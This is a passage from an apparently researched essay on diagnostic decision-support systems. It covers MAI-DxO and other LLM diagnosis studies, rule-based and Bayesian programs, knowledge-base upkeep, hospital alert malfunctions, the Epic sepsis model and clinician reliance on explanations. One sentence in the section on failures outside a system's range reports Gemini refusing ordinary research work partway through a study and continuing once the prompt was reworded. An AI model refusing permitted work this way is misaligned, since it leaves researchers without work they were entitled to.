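Most evaluations of diagnostic programs provide a complete summary of the patient, so someone has already decided which questions to ask and which tests to order. Microsoft's MAI-DxO has to make those decisions itself. It starts with a short description of the patient, asks for more of the history, orders tests, and revises its diagnosis as results arrive. In the simulation used to evaluate it, a separate language model holds the case file and releases information on request.

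DoNews' *顶刊给"AI医生"正名* (2026) describes MAI-DxO, which uses one LLM to play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses. Another picks up to three tests per round, preferring those that would distinguish between these diagnoses. A challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. A fourth tracks cost, and the fifth checks the reasoning for contradictions. In one example, a patient had falls, weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and loose teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve disease and never found the cause. MAI-DxO connected the symptoms with an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test, and diagnosed scurvy.

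Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. Without references, the physicians scored 22%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). A version of MAI-DxO designed to save money scored 81% at less than half the estimated cost of the systems it was compared with. On more ordinary cases, drawn from a database of emergency admissions according to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The results appeared in *Science* on October 22, 2026.

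The physicians worked alone, but in practice a generalist could have referred such patients to a specialist. The journal's cases are also public, so some may have been in the underlying LLM's training data, a problem that Feldman and colleagues raise about most studies of this kind. The emergency cases are better evidence about ordinary practice, and the lead was large there too. A simulation can't show whether patients would do better, and Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

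MAI-DxO is very probably more accurate than DXplain, although their scores are not directly comparable because the cases and tasks were different. MAI-DxO scored 83% on the harder task. It had to choose its own questions and then name the right disease, while DXplain only had to include the disease among 25 suggestions after doctors had entered all the findings.

Other recent studies have found similar results. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, also in *Science* in 2026, tested an OpenAI model on 76 real emergency patients. According to epocrates, the model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis for 67.1% of them in the first assessment on arrival, when doctors know least, compared with 50.0% and 55.3% for two attending physicians. The model worked only from text and could not examine the patients.

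LLMs are worse at listing possible diagnoses than at naming the final one. A Mass General Brigham study tested 21 LLMs on 29 standard cases, presented one stage at a time. All reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but performed poorly when asked for the range of diseases to consider, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. This matters for decision support because doctors often want help before the decisive result is available, when they are trying not to overlook a disease. The older programs were built mainly to list the diseases a doctor should consider.

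### A simple method that matched a language model

A high score on a multiple-choice exam need not reflect careful reasoning. Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Clues*, wanted to know how far a program could get just by counting which words appear together. They used 719 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, each with five possible diagnoses. For every question their method does the following:

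1. Ask an LLM to extract five short clinical clues, such as "double vision", without naming any diagnosis.
2. Count how often each possible diagnosis appears in a huge collection of text, and how often each clue appears near it.
3. Combine the counts with Bayes' theorem and choose the diagnosis with the highest score.

If C(d) is the number of times diagnosis d appears and C(d, x) is the number of times it appears near clue x, the score is:

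score(d) = log C(d) + the sum over all clues of log [C(d, x) ÷ C(d)]

The method makes the same independence assumption that led to overestimates of the risk of a streptococcal throat infection, but it uses counts of words instead of patients. The first term acts as the prior and the others as the likelihoods. The method treats "high blood pressure" and "hypertension" as unrelated clues, and it ignores any finding that the question describes as absent.

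Jia and colleagues compared the method with two LLMs. Using the text OLMo 7B was trained on, the method answered 46.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 44.1% for OLMo. Using a close copy of LLaMA 65B's training text, it answered 44.5% correctly, compared with 47.0% for LLaMA. Guessing would have scored 20%.

The counting method and the LLM, OLMo, had similar scores but often answered different questions correctly. Both were right on 24.8% of questions, only slightly more than the 20.6% expected if their successes were unrelated. At least one was right on 66%. A simple combination of the two reached only 47.3%, because the program could not reliably identify which one was right.

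Jia and colleagues acknowledge that these models were weak even when the study appeared. The head of Microsoft's health unit told Reuters that AI now regularly gets everything right on multiple-choice tests, and a method that scores 47% falls far short of that. The study shows that an exam score in the forties is not evidence of clinical reasoning. It also provides a readable baseline, since a doctor could look at the counts and see which clue decided the answer.

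### What each kind of system can take in

DXplain's knowledge base has more than 2,680 diseases and 6,100 findings. A finding without a matching term cannot affect the result, however important it is. The program records laboratory results only in relative terms such as "high" or "normal", so it also loses much of the difference between a slightly raised value and a dangerous one.

Images are even harder for symbolic systems. A program like MYCIN or DXplain can use an X-ray only after a radiologist has described it in the program's vocabulary. If the radiologist overlooks a faint shadow, the program can't recover it. A neural network can work from the image directly. LLMs accept ordinary notes, including findings that no designer anticipated, such as the scurvy patient's diet. But a symbolic system's vocabulary makes it clear which findings the program has and has not taken into account.

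A program that uses expert-written profiles retains every disease it has a profile for, however rare, but an expert must first write that profile. For LLMs, the important factor is how much people have written about the disease. Jia and colleagues cite work that links a model's clinical knowledge to how often the information appears in its training text. Scurvy is rare in modern hospitals but common in books, which may have helped MAI-DxO. A newly described genetic disorder could be equally rare but have only a few papers about it.

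The approaches also differ in how they handle patients with several diseases. The Leeds program assumed that every patient had exactly one disease. INTERNIST-1 looked for one disease at a time, which works well when each disease produces its own findings but less well when diseases share findings. A logic program that reasons by abduction can consider every combination, but each disease added to the program doubles the number of combinations. An LLM can suggest two diseases together without being specially designed to do so, but there is no guarantee that it has considered the other pairs.

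### What happens outside that range

A rule-based program draws no conclusion when no rule applies. This is a safe way to fail if the doctor understands that the program has no rule for the case. But if MYCIN recommended no treatment because a patient's blood and spinal fluid looked clear, a doctor might overlook pneumonia, which MYCIN had no rules for.

A Bayesian program that must choose from a fixed list can make a more misleading mistake by giving a high probability to a listed disease when the patient has an unlisted one. Suppose the patient's findings occur together in 1 in 1,000 people with appendicitis and in 1 in 100,000 people with each of the other six conditions on the list. If all seven conditions are equally common, the program gives appendicitis a probability of 94%, even though the patient fits none of them well, because the formula compares them only with one another. A designer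 can add a category for "something else", but it is difficult to estimate how often each finding would occur in it.

LLMs are not limited to a fixed list of diseases, and they usually produce a fluent answer whether or not they have the relevant knowledge. Jia and colleagues cite a test about an invented organ, on which LLMs scored 64% and physicians 27%. Since there were no medical facts to know, the models must have used hints in the wording of the questions and answers. A refusal does not reliably show that a model lacks knowledge either. Halfway through the 36 cases in the DXplain study, Gemini stopped and replied that it was only a language model, but it continued after the researchers reworded the first sentence of the prompt.

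### Whether readable models are less accurate

The claim that interpretable models are less accurate is weakest for tabular data, where each patient is a row of meaningful values such as age, pulse and blood results. In the pneumonia study that exposed the asthma problem, the additive model had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees and is much harder to read. In the stroke-risk study, a single short rule list scored 0.756, about 0.02 below the random forest's 0.774.

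Some comparisons suggest a far larger loss of accuracy from using a readable model. *WSES project on decision support systems based on artificial neural networks* cites a study by Park and Kim of 801 patients with possible appendicitis. Three neural networks were 97.8% to 99.8% accurate, while the Alvarado score, which adds up points for eight signs, symptoms and blood results, was 72.2% accurate. But the study compares networks fitted to these patients' data with an older score developed elsewhere. Fitting a new point score or additive model to the same records would have been a fairer test of whether readability reduces accuracy. Accuracy close to 100% is also rare in diagnosis, and the result would need to be confirmed on patients from another hospital.

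Interpretable systems perform worse on images and free text. No one has written rules that diagnose from the pixels of an X-ray as well as a neural network does. On written cases, the interpretable method in *Counting Clues* got fewer than half of the answers right, and it still needed an LLM to extract the clues. DXplain avoids this problem only because doctors interpret the images and text for it.

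The fifth premise is therefore easiest to defend for a narrow question with a few well-defined findings, such as whether to test for a pulmonary embolism. A hospital that chose a readable system for that purpose would lose little or no accuracy. If the hospital wanted help diagnosing any patient from notes and scans, a readable system would probably miss diagnoses that a current LLM would find. Recording a system's decisions need not reduce accuracy as much as making its reasoning readable. Decision2Care, which logs every decision but relies on an opaque network, scored near the bottom of the range of the LLM-based agents.

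## Building the knowledge and keeping it current

Any defence of the fifth premise must also justify the labour that a readable system needs. Someone must write down the system's knowledge, connect it to a hospital's data, and revise it as medicine and computer systems change. Statistical models also need maintenance, though of a different kind, so the comparison should include both.

### How experts and engineers wrote the knowledge

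Knowledge acquisition, the transfer of expertise into a program, is the critical bottleneck in building expert systems, according to *Major Lessons from This Work*. At Stanford, a medical expert usually explained how to reason about a case, and a knowledge engineer turned the explanation into rules. Experts found it easier to criticise rules while watching the program handle a particular patient than to state them in the abstract, and the first versions of their rules were often too general.

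MYCIN's builders gave experts tools to edit the rules without a knowledge engineer, but this largely failed. Experts in more complex fields had less time to spare. The builders also had no tool for reconciling experts who used different concepts, so they put one person, the "czar", in charge of keeping the rules consistent. MYCIN's almost 500 rules linked evidence directly to only 25 of its 120 listed organisms. The program covered the rest using tables and the results of earlier cultures.

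The cost of INTERNIST-1 is better documented. Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, puts the work on the knowledge base of INTERNIST-1 and its successor QMR at about 50 person-years. For each disease, a contributor, often a senior medical student, did the following:

1. Read the textbooks and then 50 to 250 journal articles, which took two to four weeks of full-time work.
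2. List every finding that at least two independent groups had reported in patients with the disease.
3. Grade how often each finding occurs in the disease and how strongly it suggests the disease.
4. Ask specialists about gaps and contradictions, then take the profile to a seminar led by Jack Myers, the project's senior physician.

The average profile had 85 findings. For 500 diseases, the reading alone takes 20 to 40 person-years. The method did not depend entirely on Myers, who had a photographic memory and spent 20 hours a week in the library. In a later experiment, experts at seven sites received the same 109 articles about perinephric abscess, a pocket of pus beside the kidney, and wrote very similar profiles.

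Miller estimates that medical knowledge about a typical disease's findings changes by 1% to 3% a year. At that rate, 500 disease profiles would need roughly 400 to 1,300 edits a year. The best treatments change much faster, so a program that only diagnoses takes less work to keep current than one that also prescribes.

When the program missed a confirmed diagnosis, Myers performed what the team called an "autopsy on the system". He changed a profile only if published evidence supported the change, never just to get that case right. The team analysed about 2,000 test cases over two decades. Every two or three years, it reran the textbook cases to check that later edits had not spoiled earlier results.

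The labour also limited what the program could represent. Harry Pople, the project's computer scientist, designed a successor that could reason about the timing and severity of symptoms. Myers had already spent ten years writing profiles and said he did not have another hundred years of work left in him. He and Miller kept the simpler profiles and built QMR around them.

### What happened when money or people left

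MYCIN's builders retired its infectious-disease rules in 1978. They had planned to test the program on hospital wards but never did.

QMR lasted longer. Miller explains that research agencies pay for innovation, and a mature program eventually stops qualifying for their funding. It then needs support from its home institution, fees from users or a commercial owner. A member of the QMR team left the university in 1990 to sell the program, and First Databank bought the business a year or two later. Sales eventually faltered, perhaps because doctors received too little training, and by 2010 QMR was off the market.

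DXplain survived because one laboratory has maintained it since 1984, with hospitals and medical schools paying for annual licences. Massachusetts General Hospital released the first version in 1986 with about 500 diseases. DXplain covered about 2,000 by the following year and later more than 2,400.

Developers usually cannot build on the older knowledge bases, which Müller, Gangadharaiah and colleagues (2019) found were either unmaintained or proprietary. In *An open access medical knowledge base for community driven diagnostic decision support*, they present an open one with more than 2,000 diseases. On 117 cases from journals and exam materials, their program ranked the correct diagnosis first 33% of the time, the same as DXplain.

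That result suggests a useful first version need not take 50 person-years, but the program's coverage was uneven. It had five or fewer findings for 42% of its diseases. It sometimes recognised "dyspnea" but not "shortness of breath". It did best on infectious and tropical diseases, because the project had begun as an aid for medical trainees in Mozambique, and many of the test cases involved such diseases.

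### How a new rule changes old conclusions

In ordinary logic, adding a fact never overturns something already proved. Rules with exceptions do not have this property. Suppose a clinic uses three rules for sore throats:

```
strep_likely(P) :- four_signs(P), not other_cause(P).
rapid_test(P)   :- strep_likely(P).
send_home(P)    :- sore_throat(P), not strep_likely(P).
```

Mia has a sore throat with all four signs of the Centor score. The program concludes that streptococcal infection is likely and orders a rapid test. Later a doctor points out that glandular fever, a viral illness, can cause the same signs, and adds an exception:

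```
other_cause(P)  :- glandular_fever(P).
```

If Mia has glandular fever, the program now withdraws both conclusions and recommends discharge, even though the new line mentions neither tests nor discharge. But some patients have both infections, and if Mia is one of them, she would leave without the test that could have found the streptococcus. A check for conflicts would not catch this problem, because the rules do not contradict one another. To foresee it, the doctor would have had to follow `other_cause` through every rule that depends on it, which is much harder with several hundred rules than with these three.

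MYCIN mostly avoided this kind of reversal because it gathered evidence for and against each organism and decided only at the end. Its certainty factors made the rules depend on one another in a different way. Two rules that each support streptococcus at 0.1 combine to 0.19, just short of MYCIN's threshold of 0.2. A third rule at 0.1 brings the total to 0.27, which makes streptococcus a candidate for treatment. Some of the builders therefore chose each new rule's certainty factor by comparing its evidence with the evidence in existing rules. This kept the scale consistent, but an expert had to study the old rules before adding a new one.

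### The curly braces problem

A rule that works in one hospital rarely runs unchanged in another, because modern alerts read the patient's record automatically and each rule has to specify where the data is. MYCIN's users instead typed in results that were already stored on other computers in the same building. The team considered connecting the machines but decided that a research program did not justify the expense.

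Arden Syntax is a language that developers designed for sharing such rules. It takes its name from the Arden Homestead in New York State, where they met in 1989. Each rule has separate sections for the data it reads, its logic and its action, among others. A reminder about amiodarone, a heart drug that can disturb the thyroid gland, might look like this in simplified form:

```
data:
    drug_start := read first {drug_code = 40};
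    last_test  := read last {lab_code = 'TSH'};
logic:
    if time of drug_start is before 1 year ago
       and (last_test is null
            or time of last_test is before 1 year ago)
    then conclude true;
    endif;
action:
    write "Order a thyroid function test.";
```

Another hospital can copy the logic and the action unchanged. But the standard traditionally left the contents of the curly braces to each hospital, because hospitals stored data differently. The second hospital might identify drugs by name, or keep inpatient and outpatient prescriptions in separate databases. Its programmers have to rewrite everything inside the braces and decide, for example, whether a single emergency injection of amiodarone counts. These decisions affect which patients get the reminder, even though the part of the rule doctors would read is the same in both hospitals.

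Shared vocabularies for drugs and laboratory tests reduce this work. So does FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health records, which the newest version of Arden Syntax uses. Each hospital must still match its own codes to the standard ones and update the matches whenever a code changes.

### Four broken alerts in Boston

Code 40 in the example comes from a real failure at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes the investigation of this and three other failures. The alerts were mostly reminders about tests and drugs rather than diagnoses, but diagnostic rules rely on the same codes and software.

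In November 2009 the hospital changed its internal code for amiodarone from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the thyroid reminder. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code, so their reminders continued. New patients would not have qualified for a reminder until they had taken the drug for a year, so at first nothing seemed wrong. The number of reminders then fell slowly as the older patients stopped treatment. The fault was found in February 2013, when the reminder failed to appear while Wright was demonstrating the system to other researchers. The hospital fixed it the next day. The system had missed an estimated 9,774 reminders, although several could have been for the same patient.

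The team then graphed how often each of the system's 201 active alerts appeared. An alert about lead testing for two-year-olds had stopped in 2009 and resumed in 2011. Someone had added conditions about the child's sex and smoking status without filling in any values, so the conditions were always false. Over 850 days, the system failed to issue about 177,000 alerts, again with many repeats for the same child.

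The team found it surprisingly hard to find out what had happened to the lead rule. Staff were supposed to record every edit in a separate database, but it contained no entry for this one, and the software's automatic log was faulty. The team had to restore old backup tapes to compare versions of the rule, and never learned why someone had changed it. Perhaps an engineer had meant to edit a different rule.

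The other two faults produced too many alerts, and users complained almost immediately. In one, the system recommended a mammogram and a cholesterol test for a healthy two-month-old boy after a software upgrade. In the other, an outside service that classified drugs restarted with a database error and no longer recognised any drug as an antiplatelet, the group of clot-preventing drugs that includes aspirin. The system then recommended antiplatelets for heart patients who were already taking them. The fault lasted 19 days because staff had trouble finding the cause, and it produced about 70,000 unnecessary alerts.

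Anyone with access could have read these rules and seen the fault in the lead rule, because a toddler's smoking status is an obviously strange condition, but nobody had a reason to look. Reading the rules would not have exposed the amiodarone fault, since 40 used to be the correct code. A trace would not have alerted a doctor either, because a doctor has nothing to question when a rule fails to produce an alert.

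### How common these faults are

Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospital software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction and 19 had one or more a year. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, while only 9 had found any through ongoing testing. None was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users. The invitation went to a mailing list, so people who had experienced problems may have been more likely to answer.

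A larger study, by Wright, Ai and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, collected 68 cases from 14 American healthcare organisations. These were the most common causes:

| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake in building the rule | 14 | An alert about an inhaled steroid also appeared for the nasal spray |
| Mistake in designing the rule | 11 | A rule meant for all heparins (anti-clotting drugs) left out one type |
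| New code or term, rule not updated | 10 | A reminder to monitor an epilepsy drug missed a new brand |
| Defect in the record software | 10 | An import routine scrambled some diagnosis codes |
| Mistake in moving rules between systems | 7 | An untested rule went live with a tested batch |

More than half of the 68 faults had been there since the rule went live. Users reported 37 of them, and testing found only 5. In 18 cases the alert failed to appear when it should have, and the true number is probably higher because people seldom notice a missing alert. One organisation relied on a staff member to switch on its flu-vaccine reminder each year, and in two years that person was on leave. In another case, an engineer corrected a shared definition of coronary artery disease for one rule and broke another that used it.

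The same kinds of fault have continued. In *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022) described nine more that involved how a patient takes a drug. A common cause was a rule whose list included forms of a drug that do not reach the whole body. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes similar patterns across healthcare organisations.

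Monitoring can reveal faults much sooner than user complaints do. At one hospital in the larger study, an alert that normally appeared more than 1,000 times a day stopped appearing when a connection to an outside service failed. No user complained, but an automatic monitor detected the change, and the fault lasted only four days. The monitor only counted alerts, so it would have worked just as well on the output of a neural network.

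Some newer projects plan for maintenance from the start. For a set of rules on chronic lung disease, *Multidisciplinary Development and Initial Validation of a Clinical Knowledge Base* proposes updating the rules every year or two, keeping the number of editors small, and repeating the internal tests after each major change. *A Knowledge Graph–Enhanced Question-Answering System for Chinese Patent Medicines in Pediatric Influenza* (2026) describes a plan to give each update a version number and to mark outdated knowledge as inactive instead of deleting it. The Boston team needed backup tapes because it had no such history.

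### The Epic sepsis model

Statistical models go out of date through data drift, a change in the data after training. The patients may change, or doctors may treat or record a disease differently. A new drug code can also cause errors. If amiodarone's code changed from 40 to 7099, a neural network trained on the old code would treat patients with the new one as if they were not taking the drug.

The best-known model to perform badly in use predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a health-record company, supplied it to hundreds of American hospitals and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation, a test on patients from outside the model's development. They found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays. At the threshold they examined, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays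 but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the alerts were for patients with sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case.

The model also had a problem like the one with asthma and pneumonia. In 2024 Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, found that its AUC was close to 0.5, no better than chance, when they counted only predictions made before doctors began acting on a suspicion of sepsis. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected the disease, such as the tests they ordered.

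Data drift made the sepsis alerts worse in 2020. Wong and colleagues compared alerts at 24 hospitals just before and after their first COVID-19 patients arrived. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%, presumably because the virus causes some of the same signs as sepsis. The Michigan hospital switched the alerts off.

Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022. The company changed the definition of sepsis, reduced the weight of antibiotic orders, and recommended that hospitals train the model on their own records. Local training should improve the fit, but each hospital then has its own version to test. As in the curly braces problem, the hospitals share a design and each must make it work with local data.

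### Retraining and replacement

The smallest update to a statistical model is recalibration. Suppose a logistic regression predicts an average risk of 10%, but the disease has become rarer and only 5% of patients have it. Subtracting about 0.75 from b₀ roughly halves the odds for everyone, so a patient whose predicted risk was 30% now gets 17%. The patients' ranking by risk stays the same, so the AUC does too. If the findings have become more or less informative, developers have to re-estimate the coefficients from recent records.

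Retraining can introduce new errors. If a sepsis alert leads doctors to treat patients early and many recover, a model retrained on those records could learn that the warning signs are harmless, just as the pneumonia models learned that asthma was protective. Developers therefore need to know which patients received an alert and how the doctors responded.

American developers normally need a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed them to get certain changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Under FDA guidance first finalised in December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, how the developer will make and test them, and their benefits and risks. For example, a developer might plan to retrain a sepsis model every year and release the new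 version only if it matches the old one's performance in every major patient group. The EU's AI Act similarly requires no new assessment for changes that the developer specified in the original one.

These plans work better for scheduled retraining than for replacing an LLM that a hospital uses over the internet. Suppliers often let customers stay on a fixed version for a time but eventually withdraw it, and a developer can't specify in advance how an unreleased model will differ. A newer version can be worse at some tasks. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same questions about whether a number was prime, and accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. Both versions are long out of date, but a hospital would still have to repeat its own tests with each replacement.

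### Repairing one error in each kind of system

DXplain missed a torn aorta because its profile counted three weeks of chest pain too heavily against the diagnosis. The same mistake could occur in any diagnostic system, but the repair would be different:

| System | How a developer finds the fault | What the developer edits | What needs retesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| If-then rules | The trace shows a rule that excludes long-lasting pain | The condition in that rule | Every conclusion that depends on the rule |
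| Disease profiles | The profile shows the weight for a long illness | That weight | Cases with long-lasting chest pain, including other diseases |
| Additive model | The curve for duration of pain shows a steep fall | The curve, or the data behind it | Accuracy and calibration on separate patients |
| Neural network | Tests on many similar cases suggest a pattern | The training data, and through them potentially all the weights | The whole model, on a broad sample |
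| LLM from a supplier | Repeated questions with different durations suggest a pattern | The instructions or reference material sent with each question | A broad sample of cases, again with each new version |

Rules and profiles are clearly easier to correct, because the developer can find the faulty entry and change it within minutes. Retesting takes longer, and INTERNIST-1's team needed its stored cases to do it. With an LLM, an instruction to consider a torn aorta despite long-lasting pain might correct this case but lead to too many scans for other patients.

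This advantage applies only after someone has noticed the error. For a narrow question such as the sore-throat rules, one responsible clinician could check the rules and their data connections every year, and the gain in transparency is worth that effort. Covering all of internal medicine takes decades of expert work followed by hundreds of edits a year, and few institutions have been willing to keep that up for long. A hospital that chooses a statistical model doesn't have to write down the medical knowledge, but it still has to monitor the output, test the model on its own patients and repeat the tests after every change.

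## Whether explanations lead clinicians to rely on the right advice

A readable system is safer than an opaque one only if clinicians read it and act on what they find. The last premise of the case for rules is that clinicians who can understand a system will take its advice when it is right and override it when it is wrong.

Trust, use and appropriate reliance are easy to confuse. A doctor who accepts all of a program's suggestions uses it heavily, but her reliance is appropriate only if the suggestions are always right. Doctors' stated trust in a program can also differ from their use of it. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites research in which clinicians said they were sceptical of AI advice but relied on it anyway.

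### What physicians wanted in 1980

Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, surveyed 146 physicians. Of these, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing at Stanford, and the other 61 were Stanford faculty and local doctors who had not. The physicians judged 15 possible requirements for a program that gives medical advice. The scale ran from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important), and these are some of the average ratings:

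| The program should... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | +1.42 |
| Be portable and available at any time | +1.14 |
| Simulate physicians' thought processes | +0.64 |
| Never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

Physicians put explanation at the top of the whole list, and they did not insist on perfect accuracy. These answers are consistent, because a doctor who expects a program to make mistakes has a reason to want to see its reasoning. But 46% of the physicians had no experience with computers, and the survey recorded only what they wanted, so it could not show whether explanations would help them catch a mistake.

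MYCIN's builders had long believed that explanations would lead clinicians to rely on the right advice. According to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, they thought doctors had rejected purely statistical programs largely because those programs could not explain their advice. They admitted that they had relied on intuition because they could not prove this without a controlled study in a clinic.

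### Why MYCIN stayed out of the clinic

MYCIN could explain its advice, and specialists who did not know its source rated that advice as highly as their colleagues'. Yet no hospital ever used it routinely. Its builders gave several reasons, and none was a weakness in its explanations:

- Most physicians seemed satisfied with how they chose antibiotics, so they had little motive to ask for advice.
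- A doctor had to find a free terminal, log on and type in answers, including laboratory results that other computers already held.
- When the shared computer was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour.
- Two of the project's medical experts, Stanton Axline and Victor Yu, were leaving Stanford just as the program needed rules for more kinds of infection.
- Funding to extend a program that already worked was hard to get, and the builders preferred to fix its technical shortcomings in a new system.

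MYCIN's builders never offered it to doctors for routine use, so doctors did not reject it. The builders expected it to fail for practical reasons, however good its advice and explanations were.

ONCOCIN, a later program for cancer chemotherapy, was designed around the clinic's routine. Doctors already filled in a paper form at each visit, and ONCOCIN replaced it with a similar form on a screen. Filling it in took 5 to 7 minutes, and doctors could use the program on their own after half an hour of training. The Stanford oncology clinic began limited use of it in May 1981.

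### Alerts that doctors override

Rule-based alerts became common in hospitals, although most concern drugs rather than diagnoses. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found that doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. The most common reasons doctors gave were that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

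A high override rate does not necessarily mean that doctors are using alerts poorly. In studies where reviewers assessed the overrides, they judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate. For allergy warnings, the share was at least 63% in every study that reported a figure, but for drug interaction warnings it ranged from 0% to 95%.

Doctors are right to override many alerts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports that only 28 of 382 medication alerts reviewed (7.3%) were clinically relevant. The researchers had chosen 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share among all alerts was probably higher. In this sample, a doctor who dismissed every alert would have been right 93% of the time but would have missed all 28 relevant ones. Printing the rule behind each alert cannot help a doctor who has stopped reading them. Poly and colleagues recommend ranking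 alerts by potential harm as well as explaining why each one appeared.

### A sepsis model that its users misunderstood

One American hospital replaced a readable rule for sepsis alerts with TREWS, an opaque machine-learning model that estimates the risk of sepsis from a patient's history and current condition. The old alert appeared when a patient met at least two standard criteria for inflammation and one for organ dysfunction. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 20 physicians and nurses who used TREWS. All of them compared it favourably with the old alert, which kept interrupting them about patients whose diagnosis was already clear.

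Most of the clinicians could not explain how the new system's logic differed from the old one's. Some wrongly assumed that it also checked whether measurements had passed fixed thresholds. The clinicians used it anyway, and did not think that understanding its logic in a particular case would change their decisions. They had come to trust it by watching how it behaved with different patients, hearing colleagues recommend it and reading about how its developers had tested it.

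Two features of TREWS probably made this easier. The developers had set it to alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction, so clinicians usually had something to check at the bedside. It was also fairly accurate. In two years of data from five hospitals, clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated, while similar rule-based alerts elsewhere were right less than 20% of the time. The interviews therefore show that doctors will use a system they misunderstand if it works well, but the interviewers did not measure whether clinicians dismissed the right alerts.

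Users of another hospital model cared more about understanding it. For *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022) interviewed 17 clinicians about a program that predicts which patients will deteriorate, partly from how often nurses write notes and what the notes contain. The clinicians wanted to see which factors had contributed to a prediction before deciding whether to trust it. Several also trusted the program more when it agreed with their own impression of the patient and less when it did not. This could remove much of the program's benefit, since it is most useful when it picks up something the clinician has missed.

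Radiologists have described similar attitudes to software that reads chest X-rays. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 11 radiologists in Thailand who used such software daily, and 10 AI experts. Neither group thought radiologists needed to understand the whole algorithm. The radiologists wanted a heat map of the suspicious areas, a confidence level, and information about which findings the software tended to get wrong. Several read the X-ray themselves before looking at the software's answer, then rechecked any area where they and the software disagreed.

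One radiologist said that an explanation "makes it look more trustworthy". An explanation could also make a wrong answer look more trustworthy, and another participant described doctors who accept the software's mistakes because they are afraid to contradict it. Most participants thought that too little trust was the more common problem. They may be right, but these were opinions, and the researchers did not test how anyone responded to correct or incorrect advice.

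### How to measure appropriate reliance

To measure appropriate reliance, researchers need to know whether the advice was right and, ideally, what the doctor thought before seeing it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, use two measures:

- Relative AI reliance covers cases where the doctor starts out wrong and the AI is right. It is the share in which the doctor switches to the AI's answer.
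- Relative self-reliance covers cases where the doctor starts out right and the AI is wrong. It is the share in which the doctor keeps the original answer.

Ideally, a doctor would score 100% for both AI reliance and self-reliance. A doctor who always defers to the AI scores 100% for AI reliance and 0% for self-reliance, and a doctor who ignores it scores the reverse.

A score that combines cases of correct and wrong advice can improve even when doctors get no better at telling the two apart. Suppose a program gives advice on 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. Doctors follow 70% of the correct advice (56 cases) and override 40% of the wrong advice (8 cases), so they respond appropriately in 64 cases. Now suppose an explanation makes them 5 percentage points more likely to accept any advice, right or wrong. They then follow correct advice in 60 cases and override wrong advice in 7,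 which raises the score to 67 because most of the advice was correct.

An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) produced much the same pattern. Explanations increased agreement with correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The combined score rose by 2 to 4 percentage points, but the paper warns against treating this as evidence that explanations helped people recognise correct advice.

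### Deliberately biased models

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations would help clinicians notice that a model was badly wrong. They asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to decide whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused a patient's respiratory failure. Without help, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

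Each participant also saw six cases with a model's prediction. In three of them, the researchers had deliberately made the model biased, as AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024) explains. Half the participants saw heat maps on the X-rays as well as the predictions. Accuracy changed as follows, with the figure for the biased model with heat maps coming from *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026):

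| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

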